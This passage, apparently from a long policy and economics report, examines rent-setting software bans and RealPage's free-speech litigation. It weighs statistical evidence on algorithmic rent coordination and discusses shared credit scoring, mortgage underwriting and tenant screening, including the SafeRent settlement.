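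Connecticut's ban also took effect in January 2026 and targets rent-setting software that analyses competitors' non-public data. In 2024, San Francisco became the first US city to ban such software, and Philadelphia soon followed. Providence, Rhode Island, brought one of the first enforcement suits in 2026.

These laws differ on the hard cases involving shared vendors. All of them cover a program that pools private leases, though California's also requires a conspiracy or coercion. New York's law could also cover a program that reads only public rents, which a ban limited to private data would not. It is less clear whether New York's law applies when landlords use separate programs that each draw only on public rents. Each vendor serves only one landlord, but its program collects data from several owners, so the wording suggests that the law could cover it. That would go far beyond federal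 law.

### The free-speech challenge to New York's law

RealPage sued New York's attorney general on 26 November 2025, before the law took effect. It claims the law violates the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). The argument is that a recommended rent is speech, much like the advice of a consultant who studies the market and suggests a price.

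Whether a court upholds a law restricting speech depends heavily on the type of speech. If a recommendation has full constitutional protection, the state must show that its law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. Few laws survive this test, called strict scrutiny. Commercial speech, such as advertising, has less protection and gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial purpose and a reasonable fit between that purpose and the law. RealPage argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2025) that its recommendations were not commercial speech, but that the law would fail either test.

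The attorney general, Letitia James, replied in January 2026 that RealPage was trying to undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech (May, 2026, *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*). Her concern has some basis, because firms that fix prices also do so through words and can't escape punishment by describing their messages as advice. But New York's law can apply even without an agreement between firms, which is what antitrust law punishes in price-fixing cases.

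On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision of New York's rent software law that prohibits landlords from setting rents based on the software's recommendations. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws* (Devlin, 2026) reports that she held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software produces them, and that the provision would probably fail intermediate scrutiny. She called the decision a "close call". Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reported that she considered RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

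RealPage therefore won the injunction, although the court rejected its argument for the strictest test. Other states would have a realistic chance of defending a more carefully targeted ban under intermediate scrutiny. A ban on pooling competitors' private data would presumably fit the aim of preventing collusion more closely than one that also covers advice based on public rents. According to economic theory, however, programs that follow public prices can also keep rents high, and the narrower ban would not cover them.

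A law that requires firms to disclose their use of an algorithm may be safer still from legal challenge, because courts are generally more tolerant of rules that require a factual statement than of rules that restrict advice. A separate New York law makes firms that set prices with customers' personal data display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* reports that the law survived a challenge from a retail trade association. A notice would tell renters that software had helped to set the rent, but it would not make cheaper housing available to them.

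In October the attorney general asked the court to reconsider and lift the injunction, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. RealPage has urged the judge to stand by her ruling, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. While the injunction lasts, the state cannot enforce the blocked provision of the rent law, but landlords who agree with each other to follow the same software can still face a price-fixing case.

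## Statistical studies of rent-setting software and rents

Courts have so far ruled on what tenants must allege and prove, but not on how much the software changed rents. Economists have tried to estimate this from rent records. In the most detailed attempt, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) conclude that landlords using the same program priced as if they were maximising their joint profit, and that this added about $25 a month to the average rent in 2019.

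### Finding out who used the software

Vendors of pricing software do not publish full client lists, so Calder-Wang and Kim compiled their own list of users. They drew on an archived conference website listing management companies that used the software between 2008 and 2011, vendors' press releases about new clients, and companies' social media posts. They matched these companies to yearly records of asking rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. The buildings contain 7.2 million flats, about half of all US flats let at market rents. By 2019, managers used pricing software for 25% of the buildings and 34% of the flats.

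The list seems fairly complete, since Calder-Wang and Kim counted 2.42 million flats in these areas that used the software in 2019, and RealPage's figures imply about 2.55 million. However, the rent records name only the company that managed each building in 2019. If an adopter took over a building in 2015, the data may wrongly count it as an adopter's building in earlier years, which makes adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they were.

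For most of the period, RealPage's YieldStar and a rival program, LRO, had similar market shares. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 but kept the two programs separate. The records end before RealPage launched AIRM in 2020, so the results do not cover AIRM or the steep rent increases of 2021 and 2022.

### Lower rents in the recession, higher rents in the recovery

Adopters tend to run newer and more luxurious buildings, so they would charge more even without the software. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared changes in rent, rather than rent levels, among buildings in the same metropolitan area whose rents had started in the same quarter of the range. If adopters' rents fell from $1,000 to $900 while rents in similar buildings without the software fell from $1,000 to $940, the researchers would attribute $40 of the fall to the software.

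| Year | Adopters' rent relative to non-adopters | Adopters' occupancy relative to non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −3.7% | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
| 2012 | +0.7% | −0.5 points |
| 2015 | +2.7% | −0.7 points |
| 2018 | +2.0% | −0.5 points |

The lower rents in 2009 suggest that the software helped landlords react to falling demand, since coordinating landlords would be expected to charge more than others in good years and bad. Adopters also cut rents further where unemployment rose more. The higher rents after 2012 are harder to interpret because a program that reacts quickly to a recovery and a program that coordinates landlords would both raise rents and leave more flats empty.

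The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In one check, Calder-Wang and Kim predicted whether a building used the software from how common the software was in the other cities where the building's manager worked. With this method, they estimated that adopters' rents fell by about 16% in 2009, and they found no sign that adopters' buildings had higher occupancy that year.

The 2009 figures are consistent with RealPage's claim that its use of private data lowered rents. But from 2012 to 2018, adopters charged more than non-adopters every year and had more empty flats.

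### Neighbourhoods with more users of the same program

Comparing neighbourhoods with different levels of adoption can help separate the two explanations. If the software only helps landlords follow demand, adopters' rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as adoption increases. In a recovery, for example, landlords without the software are slow to raise rents, so they take more than their share of tenants. As more of them adopt it, the earlier adopters can charge more and fill more flats. If the software coordinates its users, higher adoption should raise their rents and lower their occupancy.

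Calder-Wang and Kim found the second pattern. In census tracts (small neighbourhoods), a rise of 25 percentage points in YieldStar's share was associated with rents about 1% higher and occupancy 1 percentage point lower in YieldStar buildings. The same rise in LRO's share was associated with rents 1.8% higher and occupancy 1.4 points lower in LRO buildings. In each case, the other program's share made no significant difference. The results were weaker when the researchers used larger postcode areas.

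Rents that rise as the software spreads are also evidence of an agreement under Harrington's test. The fall in occupancy makes it less likely that landlords just adopted the software in booming districts, where buildings should have been fuller. But costs could still explain the pattern, because if property taxes or wages rose most in neighbourhoods where the software was spreading, landlords would have charged more and let fewer flats even without coordinating.

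### A model of how tenants choose

To deal with this problem, Calder-Wang and Kim first estimated how tenants choose between buildings, using ten large cities including Atlanta, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle. Their model has the same basic form as the demand formula in the standard laboratory market. Each type of flat has a score for each household:

score = (price sensitivity × rent) + value of the flat's features + unobserved quality + personal taste

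Price sensitivity is a negative number, so a higher rent lowers the score. The household takes the flat with the highest score or rents somewhere outside the data, such as in a house or a small building. The researchers chose the model's values so that its predictions matched each building's actual share of tenants and patterns in census surveys, such as larger households choosing more bedrooms. Richer households were less sensitive to rent.

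High rents often reflect qualities that the data do not record, such as a new park nearby, which can make tenants seem less sensitive to rent than they are. The researchers therefore used rent differences caused by competition. A building surrounded by others of similar age, size and class has to charge less than one with few close substitutes, regardless of its unrecorded qualities.

A building loses an estimated 3.3% of its tenants when it alone raises the rent by 1%. Of every 100 tenants who leave, about 79 move to homes the data doesn't cover and 21 move to another building in the data. If all the buildings in the data raised their rents together, they would lose an estimated 1.3% of their tenants for each 1% increase.

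These estimates are not very consistent with each other. If 79% of the tenants who leave one building also leave the whole group, then after a joint rent increase of 1% the group should lose about 79% of 3.3%, or 2.6%, of its tenants. The published figures are averages or medians over many different markets, so they need not match exactly, but the gap is large. It matters for the White House estimate discussed below.

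### The conduct test, step by step

A conduct test is a statistical test of whether observed prices fit independent or joint profit maximisation better. It has to work without data on landlords' costs, which researchers cannot see. Calder-Wang and Kim proceeded as follows:

1. They used the demand model to calculate the markup each building would charge if its owner maximised only its own profit, and again if all users of the same program maximised their joint profit.
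2. They subtracted each markup from the actual rent. This gave two estimates of the cost of supplying a flat.
3. They removed the part of each cost estimate that the building's characteristics and occupancy could explain.
4. They used information about competing buildings to predict where the two markups should differ most.
5. They checked which set of leftover costs had less connection with that prediction.

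Suppose two identical buildings charge rents of $1,450 and $1,480, and only the second has many neighbours using the same pricing program as it does. If landlords set rents independently, the model predicts a markup of $450 for both, which implies costs of $1,000 and $1,030. If users of the program set rents jointly, the model predicts markups of $450 and $480, which implies a cost of $1,000 for both. Independent pricing therefore explains the rents only if costs happen to be higher where users of the same program are neighbours. If the pattern holds across thousands of buildings, joint pricing becomes the better explanation.

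A score above 1.96 means that joint pricing fits significantly better, and a score below −1.96 means that independent pricing does. These are the scores for full joint pricing:

| Landlords tested | Period | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Users of LRO | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| Users of RealPage's program | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| Users of either program after the merger | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| Users of one program with users of the other | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

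The paper's text gives the first two scores as 2.67 and 2.93, which lead to the same conclusion. Both scores also stayed above 1.96 when the researchers treated all buildings run by the same management company as one firm. The last score provides no significant evidence that users of different programs coordinated, but it does not show that they competed.

If users of the same program were coordinating, and RealPage combined the two programs at once, the merger should have raised rents most where the programs had previously divided the market. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant change in rents or occupancy in the year after the merger. Users of the same program may not have been coordinating, or the two programs may have continued to run separately.

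The LRO result complicates the government's account of the software. LRO relied less on competitors' private data than YieldStar, yet joint pricing also fitted its users better, and their rents rose more steeply with penetration. Pooled private data may therefore not be the main cause of the pattern, so restricting that data might not end it.

Joint pricing could even arise by mistake. Suppose a vendor's program often changes rents in neighbouring buildings at the same time. When it raises them, few tenants move next door because rents there rose too, so the program estimates that tenants hardly react to higher rents. It then recommends high rents to every building, although nobody designed it to maximise joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim mention this kind of error among several possible causes, including programs that learn to coordinate and programs that vendors design to do so. They had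 no access to the software and could not tell which cause applied.

The test also compares only two explanations, ranking them by how well they fit the data. Both could be wrong, and an untested third explanation could fit better.

### From $25 a month to a national total

The $25 is the difference between the markups that the two explanations predict, not an observed change in rents. It came to $13.60 a month in 2009 and $24.90 in 2019, or about 1.4% of the average rent in the ten cities. If RealPage had fully coordinated the users of both programs after the merger, the 2019 figure would have been $53.10. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim presented the higher figure as their headline result, although their test did not find significant support for full coordination after the merger.

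The estimates of where tenants go help explain why the effect is small. Before the merger, each program covered about a sixth of the flats in the data. If 21 of every 100 tenants who leave a building move to another one in the data, only three or four are likely to choose a building that uses the same program. Buildings that share a program therefore keep few extra tenants among them by raising rents together. Combining the programs would double the number of tenants who move between buildings using the same program, and it roughly doubles the estimated markup.

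Calder-Wang and Kim multiply a monthly markup of $24.90 per flat by the 4.2 million flats that use the software nationwide to get a total of about $105 million a month, or $1.5 billion a year. The monthly figure is right, but the annual figure should be about $1.26 billion. The estimate is rough because it applies a 2019 markup from ten large cities to RealPage's 2023 national count of flats. It also leaves out any rent increases by non-adopters, who can charge more when adopters do.

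The software may also have raised rents without coordinating landlords' prices. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that between 2016 and 2019, landlords who didn't use it charged only about 71% of the markup that would have maximised their own profit. A landlord who lets software correct this underpricing will raise the rent even if no competitor uses the same program.

### The White House estimate of $70

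The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) published a much higher estimate in December 2024. It calculated that coordination cost tenants in buildings using RealPage's software $70 a month, or 4% of their rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

CEA assumed that landlords coordinated, citing research by Calder-Wang and Kim, and did not test this itself. It then calculated how much lower rents would be if the coordination stopped. This method gives a positive figure for any program with many users, even one that has never coordinated them. CEA calls $3.8 billion a likely lower bound because the figure leaves out rent increases by other landlords, but that holds only if landlords did coordinate.

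The calculation uses elasticities from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all apartments together. To find the elasticity for users of one program, CEA moved from the first number towards the second in proportion to the program's share of apartments. With a share of 20%:

group elasticity = 4.79 − 0.2 × (4.79 − 1.93) = 4.22

If the rent is $1,800, the markup rule implies a cost of $1,373. With that cost and an elasticity of 4.79, a landlord who priced independently would charge $1,736. The $64 difference is the estimated monthly cost of coordination.

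Higher rents in 2023 explain little of the gap between $70 and $25. The same calculation with Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 elasticities of 3.26 and 1.30 gives $109, more than four times their own estimate. A likely reason is the low elasticity for all apartments together, 1.30. Their figures on where tenants go suggest an elasticity of 2.6, which would lower the result to about $35.

| Estimate | Increase per flat per month | Share of rent | Total per year |
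|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, programs separate, 2019 | $25 | 1.4% | $1.26 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, programs combined, 2019 | $53 | 3.0% | $2.7 billion |
| CEA, 2023 | $70 | 4% | $3.8 billion |

Matt Stoller, research director at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, told Fortune (2024) that price fixing through RealPage accounted for about a quarter of rent inflation. He added that it "could be more, it could be less". The studies provide little support for so large a share. In the ten cities Calder-Wang and Kim studied, average rent rose by about $480 between 2011 and 2019, while the estimated markup from coordination rose by about $13, or $41 if the merged programs coordinated fully.

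### Whether full buildings leave anything to gain

A group of economists argues that the effect is small because apartment buildings are nearly full. If competitors have no vacant flats, a landlord's tenants have nowhere to move, so the landlord can already charge a high rent without coordinating. In the earlier example of two landlords, a limit of 60 flats per building raised the independent rent from 33.3 to 40. With 50 flats each, the independent rent would equal the joint rent of 50, and the landlords would gain nothing by coordinating.

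*Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) develops this argument with a mathematical model in which tenants arrive at random and stay for uncertain periods. It compares landlords who know only their own occupancy, landlords who know everyone's, and landlords who maximise their joint profit. In the model, the gain from joint pricing shrinks as buildings fill up. In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues apply the result to US housing, where average occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026, and call the gain at that level "tiny". They disclose that two of them, Froeb and Tschantz, have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

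The argument is a valid criticism of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. The study estimates that a landlord's costs rise steeply as a building fills up, but tenants in its model can choose any building in the area, even one with no vacancies. The model therefore probably overstates competition between nearly full buildings, and so overstates how much landlords would gain by ending that competition.

Average occupancy of 94.3% still leaves 11 empty flats in a building of 194, the average size in Calder-Wang and Kim's data, and more become available as leases end. Landlords also influence occupancy through the rents they charge. ProPublica reported that RealPage had in some cases advised landlords to accept lower occupancy to raise rents and make more money. If coordinating rents leaves flats empty, high average occupancy does not prove that landlords have nothing to gain from it. Even a small gain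 per flat can be worthwhile when coordinating costs a landlord little more than a software subscription.

Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol also find that sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder. A landlord who knows that the building next door has many empty flats will cut the rent to keep tenants from moving there, and the neighbour responds. Without the data, each landlord sets a rent to suit the average situation. Landlords with the data also raise rents when neighbouring buildings are full, but in the model the cuts outweigh these increases. Doane and colleagues therefore argue that the RealPage settlement, by restricting recent data, blocks a practice that lowers rents.

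This result depends on the model. In other theoretical models, sellers with limited stock can raise their profits considerably by exchanging information about capacity, even without colluding on price. Researchers cannot tell from the rent records which result holds, because they cannot separate the effect of shared occupancy data from the software's other effects.

Doane and colleagues' third claim, which is easier to check, is that better forecasts lead landlords to fill more flats at lower rents, because a landlord who is less uncertain about future demand has less reason to keep a flat empty in the hope of finding a tenant who will pay more. If this were the software's main effect, adopters should have had lower rents and fuller buildings in most years, but from 2012 to 2018 they had higher rents and more empty flats.

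### Separating better information from collusion

The standard conduct test does not account for how pooled data affects landlords who each maximise only their own profit. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much of the rent increase this effect could explain.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what information each landlord had, so the researchers consider every possibility that meets certain conditions. For each one, they work out what costs would make the observed rents profitable for landlords acting independently. Suppose that, at any realistic cost, even the best-informed independent landlord would charge no more than $1,850 for a flat. Shared information could then explain a rent of $1,840, but a rent of $1,900 would require something like the threat of a price war to deter landlords from undercutting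 each other.

This would be a stronger test because it does not treat every effect of pooled data as collusion. But a wide range of possible information can justify a wide range of rents, so the method may often fail to rule anything out. The abstract of the January 2026 draft, which the authors call preliminary, gives no figure for either effect.

### A comparison with German petrol stations

Petrol stations provide a clearer comparison because some have no local competitor. Stephanie Assad and three other economists (2024) studied the spread of pricing algorithms among German stations. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, Assad's team found that prices rose after adoption where two stations competed, but not where a station had a local monopoly. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better forecasts alone should have changed prices at the monopolies too.

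Later papers that cite the 2024 study give different figures for the size of the effect. Doane and colleagues report that margins rose by roughly 28% where both competing stations adopted the software. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) gives an increase of 38% after adoption.

These percentages refer to the station's margin, which is a small part of the price of petrol. If a station earns 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.50, a 28% higher margin adds less than 3 cents, or about 2% of the price. That is close to the 1.4% estimated for rents. But the $25 rent increase is only about 5% of the landlord's markup, so the software seems to have weakened competition more among the petrol stations. One reason may be that both stations in a local market had adopted it, whereas each rental program covered about a sixth of the flats.

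The German study had two advantages that rent studies lack. Petrol prices change often enough for researchers to detect when a station started using an algorithm, while Calder-Wang and Kim had one rent figure per year. The German study could also use monopoly stations for comparison, but few apartment buildings are isolated enough to serve that purpose.

### Whether rents rose more in minority neighbourhoods

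The estimates above do not show which tenants paid more. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) compares neighbourhoods in ten metropolitan areas from 2019 to 2023. It reports that the effect of large corporate landlords on rent growth was 5.9 percentage points greater in neighbourhoods where most residents were Black or Hispanic than in other neighbourhoods of the same metropolitan area.

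The study measures the share of rented homes belonging to five large property companies, rather than software use itself. Ranade describes the five as named in the Justice Department's 2024 complaint. That complaint was against RealPage, and none of the five is among the six landlords the department added later. All five appear on Calder-Wang and Kim's list of adopters, but they managed only about 13% of the flats where pricing software was used in 2019. A neighbourhood that Ranade treats as having no exposure could therefore contain many buildings where landlords used the software.

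The result is also fragile. Only 44 of the 583 neighbourhoods in the analysis had a Black and Hispanic majority. When Ranade changed the cut-off from 50% of residents to 40% or 60%, the difference was no longer statistically significant at the usual level, although it remained significant when he used the minority share instead of a cut-off. Across all neighbourhoods, a larger presence of the five companies was associated with faster rent growth when he compared cities, but with slower growth when he compared neighbourhoods within the same city.

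The reported effects also sound larger than they are. Ranade describes 2.8 percentage points of extra rent growth as the effect of doubling the companies' share, but in his formula, doubling the share from its median of 22% adds only about half a point. The reported racial difference of 5.9 points is only about 1.2 points when a neighbourhood with the median share is compared with one where the companies own nothing. The study raises a reasonable question about who pays more, but it provides little evidence that pricing software is responsible.

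### After the bans and settlements

No study appears to have measured rents after a settlement or a ban on the software. Some bans have been in effect long enough for such a study. Philadelphia's took effect in February 2025, Providence's in May 2025 and Minneapolis's in March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026).

Comparing rents before and after a ban would not be enough to measure its effect. Multifamily Dive's *Rents* reports that in the first half of 2026, rents rose in Midwestern and large coastal markets and fell in the Sun Belt, the fast-growing south of the country. Minneapolis's ban could therefore look useless or even harmful simply because rents rose across the Midwest.

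Comparing adopters with similar buildings nearby would avoid this problem, but it would tend to underestimate the benefit to tenants of ending coordination, since non-adopters' rents would fall too. The effect would also be hard to detect in one city. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added 1.4% to rents, but even with tens of thousands of buildings, in most years they could estimate the difference between adopters' and non-adopters' rents only to within about one percentage point.

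## Evidence from lending and tenant screening

Rent records include prices but not rejected applicants. The best field evidence on the access effect comes from US mortgages, where thousands of lenders rely on the same few credit files, scores and automated underwriting systems.

### Many lenders, few underwriting systems

Mortgage lending itself is not very concentrated. In 2024, 4,758 companies reported home lending to the federal government, according to MBA Newslink's *Chart of the Week*. The five largest lenders made 19.3% of the loans, according to MBA Newslink's *Inside the 2024 HMDA Data*.

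The underwriting software is much more concentrated. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses confidential records of applications from 2018 and 2019. Nearly 90% of the standard 30-year loans in its sample went through one of three systems: Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor, or a scorecard belonging to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The FHA insures loans to people with small deposits or weaker credit. The sample leaves out very large loans and applicants without a credit score.

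Desktop Underwriter alone reviewed 62% of all conventional loans (those without government insurance or a guarantee) from 2018 to 2024, according to Fannie Mae's *Leading lending forward*. It can review a borrower's loan even if the loan never goes to Fannie Mae. *Desktop Underwriter Most Popular AUS by Far in 2018* (Bancroft, 2019) reports that it processed 71% of the loans that went through any automated system in 2018, including many that Freddie Mac later packaged for investors. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders also ran 77% of the loans they kept on their own books through an automated system.

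The systems base their risk estimates on credit history, debts, income, savings and the size of the deposit. Lenders can add stricter requirements of their own, known as overlays. A borrower refused by one lender because of an overlay may therefore succeed at another, even if both use the same system. In the 2018–2019 data, lenders refused more applicants in every racial group than the systems would have.

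Lenders that use their own judgement still look at much the same facts. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) describes credit score, income and deposit as nearly universal measures of risk, largely because of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's policies.

### A second credit score

For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required scores from a single model, Classic FICO. Since 9 September 2026, every approved lender has been free to use VantageScore 4.0 instead, according to *Credit Scores*, a page from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the two companies. A newer FICO model, FICO 10T, should follow in September 2028, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026). The Federal Housing Administration will accept both newer models from January 2027.

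Lenders have adopted the new option quickly. In September 2026, 37% of conventional applications in Desktop Underwriter included a VantageScore, according to *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026). That figure overstates how far lenders have moved away from FICO, because some applications include both scores. The large lender Pennymac, for example, requires both on some of the loans it buys from other lenders.

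FICO and VantageScore can give the same person different scores. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage told Once's publication about borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Since October, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have charged the same fees for a given score under either model, so the higher score can save a borrower thousands of dollars. But Ali Ault, a loan originator, said that people with long credit histories can score lower on VantageScore. These anecdotes from people in the business do not show how often the two models would lead a lender to different decisions.

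A second score also has a limited effect, because Desktop Underwriter assesses risk by applying its own model to the details of the credit file, without using credit scores. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that the system has required no minimum score since 15 November 2025 and that its recommendation does not depend on which score the lender chooses. A higher VantageScore can reduce the fees or satisfy a lender's own minimum, but it cannot turn a refusal by Desktop Underwriter into an approval.

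Both scores also come from the files of the same three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, so lenders can now choose between formulas but still rely on the same data. The bureaus jointly created VantageScore, and American Banker's *Fannie, Freddie add VantageScore, keep tri-merge* points out that admitting the new score challenges FICO but strengthens the bureaus.

### The jump in lending at a score of 620

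A FICO credit score cutoff of 620 has influenced mortgage lenders across the United States. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2010) examined subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) that lenders had sold to investors before the financial crisis. Among loans that required little proof of income, about twice as many went to borrowers just above 620 as to borrowers just below it. People with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so differences between borrowers cannot explain the jump.

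Loans just above 620 also defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below. Keys and his colleagues concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because investors bought loans above 620 more readily. They found that the pattern at 620 faded in Georgia and New Jersey while strict laws against predatory lending made loans harder to sell, and returned after the states relaxed those laws.

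In *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014), Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman dispute this explanation. A thorough check costs a lender roughly the same for any applicant, so it is worthwhile only for riskier ones. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised lenders to look more closely at people with scores below 620, and lenders adopted that cutoff generally. Closer checks remove some bad risks, which would explain why lenders made fewer loans below 620 and why fewer of those loans defaulted. Bubb and Kaufman found the same jumps among loans where the share sold to investors did not change at 620.

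Economists disagree about whether selling loans makes lenders careless. On either view, lenders treated a trivial difference in credit score as important because a few large institutions did, without coordinating with one another. Borrowers below 620 still got about half as many loans as those just above it.

A common cut-off also affects some groups more than others. In mortgage data for 2019, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that larger shares of Black and Hispanic applicants had scores below common underwriting cut-offs.

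The minimum credit score that Fannie Mae dropped from Desktop Underwriter in November 2025 was also 620. Fannie Mae expected the change to have a negligible effect on the number of favourable recommendations, which suggests that its model already rejected most of the people the minimum had excluded. Lenders may also keep 620 as an overlay, a requirement they add to Fannie Mae's.

### Whether automated underwriting widened access

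Shared systems may still treat borrowers better than the human judgement they replaced. In 2002, three researchers connected with Freddie Mac compared its software with human underwriters on the same set of loans to lower-income borrowers. The underwriters rated roughly half of the loans acceptable, while the software accepted more than three quarters and predicted defaults more accurately. Freddie Mac had an interest in that result, but racial gaps in lending decisions have also narrowed since automation spread.

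In a study from the early 1990s, Alicia Munnell and colleagues found that lenders were about 8 percentage points more likely to refuse Black and Hispanic applicants than comparable white applicants. For 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found gaps of about 2 points for Black applicants and 1 point for Hispanic applicants. They attribute the narrower gaps to better compliance with fair-lending law. Automation may also have contributed by giving individual employees less discretion, but the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

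The gap was much larger before adjusting for risk, with lenders refusing 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The underwriting systems are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, but following their recommendations exactly would still have produced a gap of about 9 percentage points, because Black applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts on average. A shared system can keep an employee's prejudice out of a decision, but every lender that uses it also reproduces the effects of unequal credit histories.

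Evidence from lenders that use little human judgement is mixed. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* describes a study in which lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. However, those estimates did not account for credit scores. Bhutta and colleagues, who had applicants' credit scores, found no clear evidence that unexplained gaps were smaller at online lenders.

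Moving to machine learning would help some borrowers and hurt others. Suppose an older model gives everyone with a certain credit file a 6% chance of default. A better model might give 60% of them a 4% chance and the other 40% a 9% chance. The average is still 6%, but most borrowers now look safer and the rest look much riskier. If a racial group is overrepresented among the riskier borrowers, its members lose on average, even though the model doesn't use race.

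In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and three other economists used US mortgage data to compare machine learning with a traditional model for predicting default. Machine learning predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it. In the economists' model of the lending market, it widened the gaps in interest rates between groups. Bhutta and colleagues note in their summary of the study that gaps in refusals could shrink slightly. Better prediction could therefore help more people get loans but make those loans more expensive for some of them.

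### One error in a credit file

Suppose a debt collector wrongly reports a $3,000 unpaid bill against one member of the couple in the opening example. Mortgage lenders generally obtain three scores, one from each bureau's file, and use the middle one. If the bill appears in only one file, the scores might be 705, 700 and 630. The lender uses the 700, which the error does not affect. If the collector reports the bill to all three bureaus, the middle score may fall to 630.

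The bill would stay on the couple's credit reports even if they changed lenders or the lender switched from FICO to VantageScore. Desktop Underwriter also uses data directly from those reports, including collection accounts. After the lender refuses them, the couple look for a flat to rent, and the tenant screening company buys a credit file that includes the same bill. When they apply for insurance on their belongings, the insurer uses a credit-based score with a different formula, but it is also calculated from a bureau's file. Three firms with different models have treated the couple as risky because of one mistake.

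Serious errors in credit reports are uncommon but affect many people. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 consumers, correcting errors moved about 5% of the consumers' scores into a better risk category. Consumers can dispute an entry, but a bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and a landlord may let the flat to someone else in that time.

Using three files protects applicants against an error in one of them, but brokers told Bolivar's publication that a set of three reports could cost more than $200. The Mortgage Bankers Association wants FHFA to require only one score for borrowers at 700 or above. With a single file, no other bureau's score would offset an error. An error might also make an applicant whose true score is 705 appear to have 630, and so not qualify for the single-score option.

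Correcting credit files does not help people whose files contain little information. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contain less information and only in small part because of the scoring formula. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone reduced gaps in approval by about half. Applying a second formula to the same files would therefore do little for these borrowers.

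More data could help them. The newer scores can take rent payments into account, as FHFA notes, but only if someone reports the payments to a bureau. Desktop Underwriter can also assess a borrower's cash flow, but in the version Bhutta and colleagues describe, it did so only if nobody on the application had a credit score.

### Tenant reports and the SafeRent case

Tenant screening reports add court records to the credit file, and these records have their own errors. Adam Porton, Ashley Gromis and Matthew Desmond (2021) examined millions of eviction records from 12 states and found that on average 22% were ambiguous about how the case had ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. Even if the tenant wins a case, the filing may still appear in reports to other landlords. Screening companies that collect records from the same court can all repeat the mistake.

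Federal agencies have also brought charges against tenant-screening companies. In 2018 RealPage paid $3 million to settle charges that its loose matching of names had linked applicants to other people's criminal records. In 2023 a TransUnion company agreed to pay $15 million to settle charges that its tenant reports included sealed eviction records and listed single cases several times. These settlements show that the government considered the errors serious enough to act on, but not how common they are across the industry.

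The best-known lawsuit over a tenant score concerned information the score left out. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public benefit that pays much of a tenant's rent. She had references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The screening company SafeRent gave her a low score, and the building's management turned her down. When she appealed, the management said it could not override the result.

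Louis and other renters sued in 2022. They argued that the score relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, even though the voucher made missed rent less likely. They said this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that landlords decided whom to accept. In July 2023 the judge allowed the main discrimination claims against SafeRent to proceed.

SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. For five years, the company may not provide a score for applicants with vouchers anywhere in the country unless outside experts have checked that score for fairness. The settlement changed the information that every SafeRent client receives, while a successful claim against one landlord would have changed only one building's policy. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether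 the score was discriminatory or how many landlords had refused the same applicants.

### Counting people whom every firm refuses

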